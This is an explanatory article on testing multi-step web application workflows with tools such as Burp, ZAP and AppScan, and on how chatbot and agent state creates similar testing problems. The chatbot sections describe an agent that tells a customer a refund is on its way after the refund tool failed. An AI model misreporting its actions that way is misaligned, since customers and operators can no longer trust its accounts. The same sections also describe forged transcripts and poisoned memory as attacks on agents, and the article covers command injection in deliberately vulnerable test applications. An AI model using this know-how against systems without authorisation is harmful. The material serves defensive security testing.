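# Testing multi-step workflows in web applications, and what carries over to chatbots and agents

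## How web applications and chatbots keep state

A web application is a program that runs on a server and that people use through a browser, such as a shop, a bank's site or a booking system. Many tasks take several steps. A shopper logs in, fills a cart, gives an address and pays, and the server has to keep track of which steps are done. An application's *state* is whatever it keeps from earlier interactions and uses to handle the next one. State makes security testing harder, because a test that worked a minute ago may fail once the state has changed. It is also a source of faults, as when a shop ships goods to somebody who skipped the payment page.

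Chatbots keep state too, because the meaning of a message usually depends on the messages before it. Companies now connect language models to tools that look up orders or issue refunds, and a model that acts through such tools is an *agent*.

### The tester's tools

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", to gain assurance about it. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this from vulnerability scanning. A scanner checks only whether a weakness might exist, while a penetration tester exploits the weakness to confirm it. NIST warns that this is risky because testers use real exploits,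 often against production systems and real data.

The basic tool for testing web applications is the intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the tester's browser and the application. One widely used example is part of Burp Suite, a testing toolkit from the company PortSwigger. According to PortSwigger's *Burp Proxy*, a tester can use it to intercept, inspect and modify traffic in both directions, and to send any request to the toolkit's other tools. For example, if a page lets a shopper choose a quantity from one to ten, the tester can change the number to minus one after the page's own checks have run, and see what the server does.

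Fuzzing does this in bulk. The tester's software sends many altered inputs to see which ones cause faulty behaviour. IEEE's *Fuzzing* traces the first systematic demonstration to Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. *Fuzzing* by OWASP, a software security foundation, gives the example of a program that stores a user's choice among three answers as 0, 1 or 2. The fuzzer sends 3 or 255, and the program may crash if the programmer didn't handle those values.

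*Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) describes the classical web application scanner, which has no access to the source code. It first crawls the application, following links to list every page it can reach, and then fuzzes the inputs on those pages (address parameters, form fields and cookies). It cannot find a fault on a page it does not reach, and which pages it can reach often depends on what it has already done.

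### How a server recognises a returning user

Browsers and servers communicate through HTTP, the web's request-and-response protocol. The protocol's standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), defines it as stateless, meaning that the recipient can understand each request in isolation. A server may not assume that two requests on the same connection come from the same browser unless the connection is secured and specific to that browser. Statelessness lets a site's operator spread requests over many machines. But when a request adds a kettle to a shopping cart, the server can't tell whose cart it is unless the request includes something to identify it.

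A server can use cookies to keep state across requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2023), a draft revision of the cookie standard, gives an example in which the server's response includes the line `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`. The browser stores the value and sends `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` with later requests. The string is useful only because the server can look it up. (The IESG, which approves internet standards, has since approved a later version of the draft.)

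A session is the server's record that a series of requests comes from the same user. MDN's *Session management*, part of a reference site for web developers, describes the usual arrangement. When the user logs in, the server records the user's state, generates a session ID and sends a copy to the browser. The browser sends the ID back with each later request, and the server uses it to decide what the user may do. Sessions can end after a period of inactivity or after a fixed time regardless of activity. Some servers also replace the ID while the user is still logged in.

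Less commonly, the browser holds the state itself, in a token that the server has signed. Altering the token invalidates the signature, so the server can trust the token it gets back if it checks the signature. MDN notes that some software libraries have in the past accepted tokens with no signature, which would let an attacker write their own.

One-time tokens help protect against forged requests. Because browsers attach cookies automatically, a hostile website can make a visitor's browser send a request to the visitor's bank with the bank's cookie attached, and the bank's server may accept it as genuine. A common defence is to put a fresh, unpredictable token in each form and reject any submission that lacks it. The hostile site cannot read the token, so it cannot include it in a forged request. The same check also blocks a tester from replaying a request recorded yesterday, because the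 recording contains an old token.

The database also keeps state. Orders, stock levels and account balances outlast every session, and other people's requests may change them between the tester's requests.

Keeping state causes familiar problems for testers, which PortSwigger's *Sessions settings* describes. The application may end the testing session, require a token that changes with each request, or accept the request under test only after a series of other requests has put the application in a suitable state.

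### A web application as a machine with states

Doupé and colleagues define state broadly, as "anything that influences the web application's server-side code execution." This includes the database, the file system and even the time of day. The definition does not depend on where the data is stored or what the programmer called it, so it is also useful for chatbots.

They model the application as a Mealy machine, a standard device from the theory of computation. At any moment the machine is in some state *s*. It receives an input *i*, here an HTTP request, and two rules settle what happens:

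- output = λ(*s*, *i*), the page that comes back;
- next state = δ(*s*, *i*), the condition in which the machine waits for the next request.

In a Mealy machine, the input and current state together determine the output and the next state. An ordinary Mealy machine has finitely many possible inputs and outputs. A web application can receive infinitely many different requests, so Doupé and colleagues use a symbolic version without this limit.

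Their example application has three pages. Anyone can open `index.php`. Opening `login.php` logs the visitor in, and `view.php` is accessible only after that. There is no way to log out. A visitor might request index, login, index, view, index, view. The application's state machine has two states, S0 before the login and S1 after it.

| State | Request | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | `index.php` | index page without a link to the view page | S0 |
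| S0 | `login.php` | response to the login | S1 |
| S1 | `index.php` | index page with a link to the view page | S1 |
| S1 | `view.php` | view page | S1 |

In the two rows for `index.php`, the same request returns different pages because the state changed in between. An ordinary site map, drawn by noting which page led to which, would show that a visitor can go from index to view, but not that the visitor must log in first.

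A scanner has to fuzz `index.php` twice, once in each state, because the server may run different code each time. Fuzzing `login.php` is harder because the scanner has to send dozens of altered requests. If the first one succeeds, the application moves to S1, and every later request runs different code from the code being tested. The scanner then has to detect the change and find requests that lead back to S0, but this application has none. Doupé and colleagues built a scanner that infers such a state machine from the outside.

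Their second example, a small shop, has changes that are even harder to undo. A customer who puts an item in the cart, logs out and logs in again finds the item still there, so logging in again does not reset the application for the tester. Once the customer has bought the item, no sequence of requests leads back to the state in which it was only in the cart. A tester who wants to try the payment step a hundred times needs a hundred carts or a way to restore the database.

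The Mealy machine model is slightly narrower than the definition because it changes state only when it receives an input. In a real application, a session can expire without any input, and another customer can buy the last kettle. Testers can often work around this limitation by working quickly on a private copy of the application. The model also assumes that the same input in the same state always gives the same output, which may not hold for language models.

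### Four places where a conversation keeps state

For example, a shop might have a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer asks where her kettle is. The agent looks up the order and replies that it arrived on Tuesday. She says it leaks and asks for her money back, and the agent asks whether it should refund the full price to her card. She answers "yes", and the agent issues the refund. A turn is one user message and the reply to it, so this conversation has three turns. A week later, she opens a new chat to ask about a replacement.

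Like the request to put a kettle in the cart, her "yes" can't be understood on its own, so something has to supply the missing context.

The simplest way for a chatbot to keep state is for the application to send the model the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this as the default. The service is stateless, so the caller supplies the full history. When the customer answers "yes", the shop's software sends the model her first question, the result of the order lookup, her complaint and the agent's replies, followed by "yes". OpenAI's *Conversation state* documents the same pattern for OpenAI's models.

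As with the signed token, the state travels with the request, but most of the transcript is ordinary text that the caller can rewrite. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude and that developers can write their own. The caller is normally the shop's own server, and the shop has no reason to falsify the transcript. But if the shop keeps the transcript in the customer's browser and forwards whatever the browser returns without checking it, the customer can edit it to show that the agent approved something it never approved.

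**A conversation stored on the server.** Alternatively, the shop's software can send "yes" and an identifier, much as a browser sends a session cookie. OpenAI offers a conversation object with a durable identifier, which stores messages, tool calls and tool results. A developer can also chain responses by having each request refer to the previous response. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but those attached to a conversation object have no such limit. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. If the customer spends ten minutes looking for her receipt, the shop needs another copy of the conversation to continue.

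This changes who stores the text, but the model still has to process it, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier input in a chain as if the developer had sent it again. The tester, however, can no longer edit earlier turns and has to reach a given point in the conversation by going through the turns before it. Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations*, the manual for a chatbot testing product, therefore gives separate instructions for the two cases. The tester creates a session once and passes its ID on every turn if the target stores the conversation, and otherwise resends the history.

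Some products keep neither. *Redteaming a Chatbase Chatbot*, a guide from the testing-software maker Promptfoo, notes that many applications treat each query as a new conversation, and calls them inherently more secure because an attacker has no history to manipulate. That is right about the transcript, but it doesn't address the other two places where state can be kept.

**Memory that lasts across conversations.** Some products save notes from one conversation and add them to the model's input in the next. When the customer comes back a week later, the new chat has a new transcript and a new identifier, but the agent may still ask about her leaking kettle. An error in a saved note, or a sentence that somebody planted there, also carries over. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists the poisoning of persistent memory among the threats that go beyond testing a model one turn at a time.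 With this kind of memory, starting a new conversation does not give a clean test, just as logging out of a web application does not if the cart survives the logout.

**Changes made by tools.** Once the agent has issued the refund, the shop's database records it and the money is on its way to the customer's card. Deleting the transcript, the stored conversation and the saved notes would not undo the refund. It is like the purchase in Doupé and colleagues' shop, except that a language model sends the request instead of a browser. The change can also affect later conversations, even without a memory feature. When the customer asks about a replacement, the agent looks up the order and the tool returns its refunded status. Even an application that treats every message as a new conversation has this kind of state if it has a tool that can change something.

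The transcript can also differ from the database. If the refund tool fails but the agent tells the customer that her money is coming, the transcript will show a refund that isn't in the database, and the agent will base its next reply on that error.

### The claim about web testing tools

Several security firms and writers hold that older testing methods do not fit systems built on language models. Outpost24, which sells security testing, argues in *When Defense becomes Dialogue* that a conventional web penetration test of an AI assistant will find a chat interface and very little else, because standard scanners and methods were not designed to test how readily a model follows instructions or what tools it can call. Palo Alto Networks' *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* emphasizes vulnerabilities that emerge only in extended conversations. cph-sec's *Advanced Persistence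 and Chaining*, a self-published handbook chapter, says that an attacker can exploit traditional software flaws in a single request but often needs a sequence of turns to exploit a language model.

Together, the three suggest that tools derived from web testing work one request at a time and therefore miss attacks spread over a conversation. None of them makes the whole argument, but the claim is specific enough to test.

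## Session rules and macros that replay earlier steps

By default, Burp's scanner takes a single request, sends it many times with a different change each time, and examines the responses. As Veres-Szentkirályi explains in *Testing stateful web application workflows* (2016), this works when each request leaves the server's state unchanged. But if the first test uses up a token or completes a purchase, the server is no longer in the right state for the second.

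Burp lets the tester record the steps that must come before a request and then replays them automatically. Stuttard announced this feature in *Burp v1.4 preview* on 23 March 2011. In earlier versions, Intruder, the Burp tool that sends a request repeatedly with different values, had a cruder option that could run one chosen request before each attack request to get a new cookie. Version 1.4 replaced that option with general rules, and Burp's 2026 documentation describes much the same design with a few more actions.

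### How Burp prepares a request

A macro is a recorded sequence of one or more requests that Burp can replay. A session handling rule determines when Burp runs a macro or updates the cookies and parameters in an outgoing request. Each rule has a scope, which limits it to certain Burp tools, addresses or parameter names, and a list of actions that Burp carries out in order.

In an example from Stuttard, a tester wants to send altered inputs to a form that creates new users. Only logged-in users can reach the form, and the server rejects any submission without a fresh one-time token. The tester sets up three rules.

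The first rule adds cookies from Burp's cookie jar, which stores the cookies that websites issue during the test. All of Burp's tools share the jar, and by default Burp fills it from proxy traffic. If the tester logs in with a browser, the scanner can use the same session.

Another rule covers the whole site and checks that the session is still valid. Burp runs a macro that fetches the user's landing page, then searches the response for text the tester has chosen, such as a "log out" link. According to PortSwigger's *Session handling rule editor*, Burp can search the headers, the body or the address of a redirect. If the session has ended, Burp runs a second macro to log in again and puts the new session cookie in the cookie jar. If logging in involves a code from a physical device or a puzzle that only a person can solve, Burp can ask the tester to log in by hand.

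The tester can also set Burp to make this check only once every few requests. This saves time, but if the session ends between checks, the tests that run before the next check have no login and probably find nothing.

The last rule applies only to the form's own address. It runs a third macro, which fetches the page containing the form, and copies the token from that page into the test request. According to PortSwigger's *Macro editor*, Burp finds the token by searching the earlier response for a form that submits to the same address and has a field with the same name. If the site keeps the token in JavaScript instead, the tester has to specify where it is.

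While the session lasts, each test takes three requests: one for the landing page, one for the form and one for the test itself. Stuttard warns that responses will therefore take longer.

According to PortSwigger, session rules don't update a parameter while Burp is fuzzing it. If they did, Burp would replace every bad token with a good one, and the tester would never find out whether the server checks tokens. Most of these rules also don't apply to scans that start with a crawl, because Burp manages the session itself during those scans.

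### The "ping" application

Veres-Szentkirályi wrote a small, deliberately vulnerable application to show why such rules are necessary. One of its functions runs `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer responds over the network. The user loads a page, submits the number of packets to send, and gets a second page for entering the name of the other computer (the host). When the user submits the host, the server runs the command.

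The server puts the user's text into the command line without checking it, so a user can add a command to the host name and the server will run that too. This fault is known as command injection. Veres-Szentkirályi says that "most experts see the vulnerability just by looking at it." A scanner doesn't have access to the code, so it has to get a payload (an altered input meant to trigger a fault) to the command line.

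He describes three server states:

| State | Stored in the session | Sent in the request | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | nothing | nothing | asks for the packet count |
| S2 | nothing | packet count | stores the count and asks for the host |
| S3 | packet count | host | runs `ping`, then deletes the count |

These states combine what the server has stored with what it has just received. The Mealy machine model of Doupé and colleagues would have only two states here, because the server's memory either holds a count or doesn't.

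The scanner fails because the server deletes the packet count after using it once. Suppose the tester goes through the process in a browser and then gives the host request to the scanner, which has 200 payloads to try. The tester's own visit has already used up the count, so for every payload the server ignores the host and returns the page that asks for a packet count. Even if the session had still held a count, only the first payload would have reached the command line. None of the responses looks like an error, so the scanner has nothing to report. When Veres-Szentkirályi ran Burp's scanner on both form submissions, it missed the command injection and reported one unrelated issue, which he considers a typical false positive.

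The macro for this application needs only one request, which submits the packet count. It can leave out the opening page because the server never checks whether the user has loaded it. Burp sends the count, the server stores it, and the payload then arrives in state S3 and reaches the command. The server then deletes the count, so Burp sends it again before the next payload. Testing 200 payloads this way takes 400 requests, half of them for setup. The scan should expose the fault, although Veres-Szentkirályi shows only how to record the macro and gives no scan result for "ping".

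The two requests in each pair also have to stay together, but scanners often run several tests at once. If two tests share a session, both may submit a count before either submits a host. The first host request then runs the command and deletes the count, so the second gets the opening page. Its payload goes untested, and the scanner doesn't detect this. TrustedSec's *Intro to Web App Security Testing* advises that testers who fetch one-time tokens with macros may have to limit the scan to a single thread. The 400 requests would then run one after another.

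### The "traceroute" application

The other vulnerable function runs `traceroute`, which lists the machines between the server and another computer. Its single form has a one-time token (a nonce) in a hidden field. The server runs the command only if the submitted nonce matches the copy in the session, and then deletes that copy.

Burp has to carry a new value from one response into the next request here, so replaying a recorded request is not enough. Veres-Szentkirályi's macro fetches the form that contains the nonce. Burp's documentation said its automatic analysis could find such values, but it missed this one, so he selected the nonce in the response by hand and Burp wrote an extraction pattern from his selection. To test this, he sent a request with an old nonce. Burp's session tracer, which logs what the rules do to each request, showed that Burp had replaced it with a new one.

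With the rule in place, the scanner quickly found the command injection and correctly identified the host field as vulnerable. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence of how it performs on real applications, since he had written this application himself and knew which fault to look for.

### When the error appears at a later step

In some workflows, a payload reaches the right code but its effect shows up only on a later page. Two months after the preview, PortSwigger's *Professional 1.4beta3* (2011) added the post-request macro for such cases. Burp sends the test request, replays the remaining steps, and can then give the scanner the last response instead of the test request's own.

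The "ping" application also has a fault of this kind, because it puts both the packet count and the host into the command line unchecked. If the scanner submits a payload as the count, the server stores it and returns the usual form for the host. The payload takes effect only when the next request supplies a host, so a scanner that checks only the response to its own request finds nothing unusual. A post-request macro that submits a fixed host would make the server run the command, and the scanner could then examine the output. This again takes two requests per payload.

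In *Testing Multi-Step Forms (Part 2)*, Skiba (2018) tests a payment form with two pages of input, 13 fields in all, and a summary page. He runs one macro before the test request and another after it. The first macro loads the first page without sending a stored cookie, so that the server issues a new session token each time. Burp then requests page two by submitting the first page's fields with the payload in one of them. The second macro requests the summary, which Burp displays instead of page two, so Skiba can see what the application did with the payload.

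He also shows what happens if the rule's scope is too broad. If the rule covers the whole site, a request for an unrelated text file makes Burp load the first page of the form, fetch the file, and then load the summary, so the tester sees the summary instead of the file. Burp would also run both macros for every other request to the site, which slows the test and fills the logs.

Replaying the remaining steps can have side effects. If the last step of a shop's checkout places an order, testing 200 payloads may place 200 orders. A macro can fill a new cart before each test, but it can't restock the items already ordered.

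### Recorded sequences and scripted proxies

In Burp, the tester has to decide which steps come before and after each request under test. AppScan, a commercial scanner, works this out from one recording of the whole process. HCL Software's *Multi-step operations* gives the example of a shop with a cart page, a payment page and a confirmation page. AppScan requests the cart before each test of the payment page, and the cart and then the payment page before each test of the confirmation page. With 200 payloads for each of the last two pages, testing the payment page takes 400 requests and testing the confirmation page takes 600, unless AppScan can skip some of the replays. HCL Software suggests recording no more than five operations, with at most 25 steps in each and 70 steps altogether.

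AppScan can also replay the user's clicks and keystrokes instead of the raw requests. This is slower, but it may work better on sites that rely heavily on JavaScript.

ZAP, an open-source proxy and scanner, has a similar feature. *Multi-step scanning in ZAP* (2014), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Denmark, presented a proof of concept for scanning sequences of requests. ZAP's *Sequence Add-on Changelog* dates the add-on's first version to April 2015. In a January 2025 release, the developers changed how it scans and promoted it to beta.

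The tester makes one sequence for each multi-step operation and can import it from a HAR file, a standard format for recorded web traffic. According to ZAP's *Automation Framework Support*, ZAP looks for form values that later requests use and carries them forward automatically. It can also check that each replayed response has the expected status code and roughly the expected length, so the tester can notice that a replay has gone wrong before trusting the scan.

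Replaying requests that require a login has caused problems, though. Srikanth, in *How to change API request Order*, reported that ZAP replayed an imported recording with empty cookies and that the server refused the requests. A ZAP developer explained that ZAP omits recorded cookies by default because an authenticated scan should supply current ones. This default is reasonable, since the recorded session has probably expired, but a tester who doesn't know about it will see the server refuse the scan's requests. The developer suggested changing the setting, but a user replied that this did not work.

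Testers who can program can use a script instead. Veres-Szentkirályi repeated his "traceroute" test with two free tools: mitmproxy, an intercepting proxy that can run Python scripts, and commix, a scanner for command injection. By itself, commix found nothing, for the same reason as Burp's scanner. He then sent its traffic through mitmproxy with a script of fewer than twenty lines. For every request from commix, the script fetched the form using the same cookies, read the nonce, and put it in the request. Commix then found the fault and exploited it, giving him an interactive command line on the server.

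This arrangement separates the scanner from the state handling. Commix does not handle the nonce, and the script works the same way whatever payload it carries, so a tester could put the same script behind a different scanner. However, somebody has to write a script for each workflow.

### Replaying one user's requests as another

Testers can also change the session to find out whether one user can reach another user's data. PortSwigger describes a test with two accounts, in which the tester takes a request the first user made, replaces the session cookie with the second user's, and sends it again. In the kettle shop, this would mean requesting one customer's order page while logged in as another customer. If the server returns the order, it is checking that the visitor has logged in but not that the order belongs to them. In PortSwigger's example, the server returns the second user's account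 details, not the first user's.

Burp can do this for a whole site. The tester explores the application as one user, then Burp requests the same pages in a different session and compares the responses. Stuttard announced this feature in the same 2011 preview, where he also criticized how fully automated tools test access controls.

PortSwigger notes that two users' home pages will differ because they show different names, which has no bearing on security. Identical responses can be just as harmless if the page is public. The tester needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether a test has found a fault, and software can't get one by comparing pages alone. ZAP's *Access Control Testing* therefore has the tester state in advance which users may reach which pages. ZAP can then report any page that a user reaches in violation of those rules.

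Requests that change data are harder to replay. Suppose the first customer cancels an order and the tester sends the same cancellation as the second customer. The server may refuse only because the order no longer exists, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the access control works. The tester needs a new order for each attempt. If the form has a one-time token, the tester must also fetch one from the second customer's session.

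In *ZAP Automation Plan*, McLeman (2025) describes testing a company portal with ZAP. He wanted to go through the portal as the most privileged user, then repeat those steps while logged in as a less privileged user and confirm that the server refused. ZAP could check most pages, but to test deletion it had to create an item first and then pass the new item's identifier to the next request. Simon Bennetts, who leads the ZAP project, first recommended Zest, ZAP's scripting language, which can pass values between requests. When McLeman asked about logins, Bennetts replied that he didn't think Zest scripts could make authenticated requests at the time.

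A successful access control test displays one account's private data to another, so the tester should own both accounts. El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock say that concern about leaking unknowing users' data had kept researchers from studying access control faults on live sites. They built a framework for testing such sites from the outside without exposing other people's data.

### Where macros fall short

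Macros take a lot of work to set up. Stuttard conceded in 2011 that the configuration is often complex and that "mistakes are easily made." The tools have improved since then, but it still takes NetSPI's *Macros Demystified* three training videos and a practice application to teach them. For complicated workflows, NetSPI advises testers to reproduce the browser's behaviour by hand, look for steps to skip, write down the addresses, and alternate between setting tokens and testing the macro. The finished macro may cover only one path. Skiba's macros test one page of his form, and he notes that an insurance site may ask different questions for health and car policies. Each branch would need its own recording.

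Mistakes in session rules and macros are serious because they are hard to notice. If a macro leaves the server in the wrong state, the scanner finds no faults, and its report looks the same as one for a secure application. A clean result doesn't mean very much until the tester has checked the session tracer or confirmed that the scanner can find a known fault.

A macro also sends the same requests however the application responds, apart from the values that the tester has told Burp to carry over. If the shop adds a page asking for a delivery date, the macro will send its next recorded request without filling in that page. The tester can have AppScan replay a recording and mark any request whose response has changed. This offers some protection, but AppScan then leaves the marked requests out of the test. The problem would be worse with a chatbot, which may phrase its question differently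 each time.

Extracting values by pattern is fragile too. Burp finds a custom value by its position, by the text around it, or with a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. Veres-Szentkirályi points out that regular expressions can't fully describe HTML's nested structure, so they may be unable to extract some values. A pattern can also break just because a developer puts the token's value before its name in the page. His mitmproxy script avoids this by parsing the page and looking up the field called "nonce". Burp's current rules can call extensions, so testers can use their own code there too.

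A more basic limit is that the scanner varies one request while the macro holds the others fixed. This does no harm in the "ping" application, because a bad host and a bad packet count each cause a fault on their own. But suppose a shop miscalculates the total only when the cart contains a negative quantity and the customer later enters a discount code. If the macro always puts one kettle in the cart, the scanner can try every discount code it has without triggering the fault. The tester can change the quantity in the macro to -1 and run the scan again, but has to think of doing so. Testing every combination is rarely practical. With 200 values for each of two steps, there are 40,000 combinations, and at two requests each, the scan would need 80,000 requests.

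## Scanners that work out an application's state

A macro helps only if the tester already knows which steps put the server in the right state. Doupé and colleagues built their scanner to work out those steps itself. It starts with the application's address and, where necessary, a username and password. It then infers from requests and responses alone when the state has changed, which request changed it, and whether the application has returned to an earlier state.

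### Detecting a change

Under the Mealy machine model, if the scanner repeats an earlier request and gets a different response, some request in between must have changed the state. Until it has such evidence, the scanner assumes that the state is the same. (This rule fails on chatbots, which may answer the same message differently each time.)

In the kettle shop, the scanner might request the home page, submit the form that puts a kettle in the cart, open a page about delivery, and request the home page again. If the home page now has a link to the checkout, either submitting the form or opening the delivery page changed the state.

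If the scanner compared whole pages, it would constantly mistake differences such as the time or a new advertisement for a change of state, so it compares only links and forms. It records each one's position in the page, the address it leads to, and the names and values of its parameters. Doupé and colleagues reason that links determine what a user can do next, so a change of state should alter them. But the scanner will miss a refund that changes the balance on an account page without changing any of the page's links.

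The comparison also has to be loose, since a cart with two kettles may have more links than a cart with one. The scanner stores pages in a tree that branches where their links differ, and it can treat all the pages on a branch as one page if there are enough of them. Pages on a branch near the root have less in common, so the scanner requires more of them. The minimum for a branch *n* levels from the root is 8(1 + 1/(*n* + 1)) pages, which is 12 at level one and 10 at level three. This grouping also keeps the scanner from crawling an online calendar forever.

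### Finding the request responsible

Once the scanner has detected a change, it gives each request in between a score and blames the one with the highest:

score = 1 − (1 − (*t* + 1)/(*s* + 1))² + *b*/(*d* + 1)

Here *s* is the number of times the scanner has sent the request, and *t* is the number of times it has identified that request as the cause of a change. The distance *d* is the number of requests between this one and the repeated request that revealed the change. The bonus *b* is 0.2 for a POST request and 0.1 for a GET request, because browsers normally use POST to submit data and GET to fetch pages, and under the HTTP standard GET requests should not change anything.

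Suppose the scanner has sent a POST four times and identified it once as the request that changed the application's state, and two requests came after it. The fraction is 2/5, so the first part of the score is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The bonus adds 0.2/3, or about 0.07, for a total of about 0.71. Suppose also that a GET came immediately before the repeated request, and that the scanner has sent it nine times without ever identifying it as the cause of a state change. The GET scores 1 − 0.9² + 0.1 = 0.29. The scanner therefore selects the POST, even though the GET was more recent.

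A request's history affects its score much more than its type does. At equal distance, the bonus for a POST is at most 0.1 larger than the bonus for a GET. A request that the scanner has sent only once and never identified as the cause of a state change scores 0.75 before any bonus, so new requests are strong candidates. If the scanner picks the wrong request, that request's score falls as the scanner repeats it and the state doesn't change.

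### Merging states and getting back to them

At first the scanner counts every change as a new state. Logging in and out would therefore produce three states, although the application may have only two. The scanner merges duplicates by solving a graph colouring problem, a standard problem in which points joined by a line must have different colours.

The scanner treats each state as a point and joins two states if the same request produced different pages in them, or if they have no pages in common. In the login example, the home page in state 2 differs from the one in states 1 and 3, so the scanner joins state 2 to both. States 1 and 3 show the same home page, so it doesn't join them. The scanner colours state 1 red and state 2 blue. State 3 can't be blue because it is joined to state 2, so the scanner colours it red and merges it with state 1, which has the same colour. When several colours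 are possible, the scanner picks the newest one, because an application is more likely to return to a recent state than to an old one.

Then it checks the result. If the same request leads from two merged states to two different states, the merged states can't have been the same, so the scanner joins them with a line and colours the graph again. It repeats this until it has no more lines to add.

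The scanner sends requests one at a time because parallel requests would make it hard to tell which one changed the state. It also prioritizes links that are unlikely to change the state, so that it explores most of a state before it risks leaving that state permanently.

After the crawl, the scanner resets the application and goes through the recorded requests again, fuzzing each one. If a request doesn't change the state, the scanner fuzzes it as any other scanner would. If an altered request does change the state, the scanner looks in its state machine for requests that lead back to the previous state. If there are none, as after a purchase, or they don't work, the scanner resets the application to its starting point and repeats every earlier request from the crawl. Doupé and colleagues suggest running the application in a virtual machine to make resets easy.

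### The test on eight applications

Doupé and colleagues compared their scanner with two open-source scanners, w3af and skipfish. Their baseline was wget, a program that simply follows links and downloads pages. The table shows how much more of the application's code each scanner ran than wget did, as a percentage.

| Application | Test account | State-aware scanner | w3af | skipfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
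| Gallery | no | 16.2 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| WordPress 2 | no | 14.5 | 12.5 | −18.3 |
| WordPress 3 | no | 9.8 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| phpBB 2 | yes | 38.3 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| phpBB 3 | yes | 115.5 | 16.2 | 60.2 |
| SCARF | yes | 67.0 | 21.6 | 55.7 |
| Vanilla Forums | yes | 30.9 | 1.1 | −2.3 |
| WackoPicko | yes | 241.9 | 101.2 | 194.8 |

The comparison with w3af is the most informative because the new scanner used w3af's fuzzing component. Doupé and colleagues attribute the whole difference in coverage to state-aware crawling. The difference was at most two percentage points in the three applications tested without an account, and about 30 to 141 points in the other five.

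Some of that difference may arise because the new scanner had a username and password, so it could log in again after logging itself out. The other scanners had no way to use a password, so Doupé and colleagues gave them a saved session cookie, which was probably useless after a logout. Logging back in is part of handling state, but a scanner could do it without inferring a state machine.

The new scanner found nine real vulnerabilities and reported one false positive. W3af found six and reported ten false positives. Skipfish found 20, but 14 of them came from the same fault on an error page. Scanners with more coverage did not always find more vulnerabilities. In WackoPicko, a deliberately vulnerable photo site, the new scanner ran far more of the site's code than w3af did, but both found five vulnerabilities.

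Two older scanners, w3af and skipfish, missed a cross-site scripting (XSS) vulnerability in the comment form of SCARF, a conference website. XSS lets an attacker put JavaScript into a page so that it runs in another visitor's browser. W3af logged itself out before it reached the form. Skipfish reached the page but labelled it "Response varies randomly, skipping checks" because skipfish itself kept changing the page. It missed a similar vulnerability in WackoPicko's guestbook for the same reason.

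The inference rule works only if nobody else is using the application. If another visitor leaves a comment, the scanner may wrongly attribute the change to one of its own requests. Even on private copies, Doupé and colleagues had to edit three of the eight applications to reduce such outside influences. In both versions of phpBB, they removed a list of recently active users because it changed with time.

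### Burp walks the path again

Restoring a virtual machine is impractical on a live site. In mid-2018 PortSwigger released a redesigned Burp scanner that returns to a page by repeating the steps that lead there. The old crawler put links in a queue and requested them in turn. *Web application cartography* (Shelton-Lefley, 2021) explains that if a tester hadn't set up the right macro, the old scanner could log itself out halfway through and keep sending attacks that no longer reached their target.

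The new crawler builds a map of locations and the links between them. It recognises a location by its content, because an address may change on every visit or lead to different pages at different times. It always reaches a link by navigating to it, either from the current page or by going back to the start, clearing its cookies and following links from there.

*Detecting changes in application state* (Stuttard, 2018) gives the example of a shop whose cart link leads to an empty cart until the crawler has added a product. A simpler crawler might treat the link as random, much as skipfish did. Burp identifies the steps that fill the cart, so it can return to the full cart later and test the functions available there.

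A page may also differ because something changed in the database. To tell the two cases apart, Burp repeats every path it has recorded to that page. If the short path still leads to the empty cart, the crawler's own steps caused the difference. If no path leads to the old version any more, the application has changed.

Burp then needs an efficient way to test one request with hundreds of payloads. *Automatically maintaining session during scans* (Stuttard, 2018) describes how Burp finds the shortest path to the request, follows it once to get fresh tokens, and then tries to shorten it. Often the last request is enough by itself. If the form has a one-time token, Burp also has to repeat the request before it. A few high-security sites protect every step with such a token, so Burp has to follow the full path each time. For a path of four requests and 200 payloads, these cases would take 200,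 400 and 800 requests. A tester using macros has to choose among these three approaches by hand.

A payload can also end the session, for example by triggering a firewall. Burp therefore periodically resends the original request and checks that the response is still as expected. If it is, Burp sets a checkpoint after the last completed test. If the session has ended, Burp gets a new one, returns to the checkpoint and repeats the tests since then. This rollback applies only to Burp's list of tests and does not undo changes in the application, such as orders that the payloads have placed. Session rules set up by hand have no rollback.

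Some links return very different pages for no reason Burp can detect. According to PortSwigger's *Crawling*, updated in August 2026, Burp then records two locations for the link and can usually still navigate the application if this doesn't happen too often.

Academic comparisons often leave out Burp because it is closed source, but *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included it in a test on 12 applications. Burp covered more pages than Black Widow, an academic scanner, on nine applications and fewer on two. The paper's own scanner, which uses a language model, covered more pages than Burp on eight. Between 30% and 93% of Burp's requests succeeded, depending on the application. The page counts are a rough measure. Black Widow's count for the online shop PrestaShop was a single page, although in an earlier test it had run more of the shop's code than any rival.

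### Following input to where it reappears

Eriksson, Pellegrino and Sabelfeld, in *Black Widow* (2021), criticise the 2012 scanner for relying on resets and replayed requests. A comment form may contain an ID that changes each time, so an old request fails even in the right state. Their scanner, also called Black Widow, instead controls a real browser and repeats actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form.

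For every action, Black Widow records which action came before it. To repeat an action, it follows this chain back to a GET request, which it treats as a safe starting point, and then carries out the later actions in order. This is a compromise for speed, because some sites change state on GET requests. A tester can make Black Widow go back to the beginning instead.

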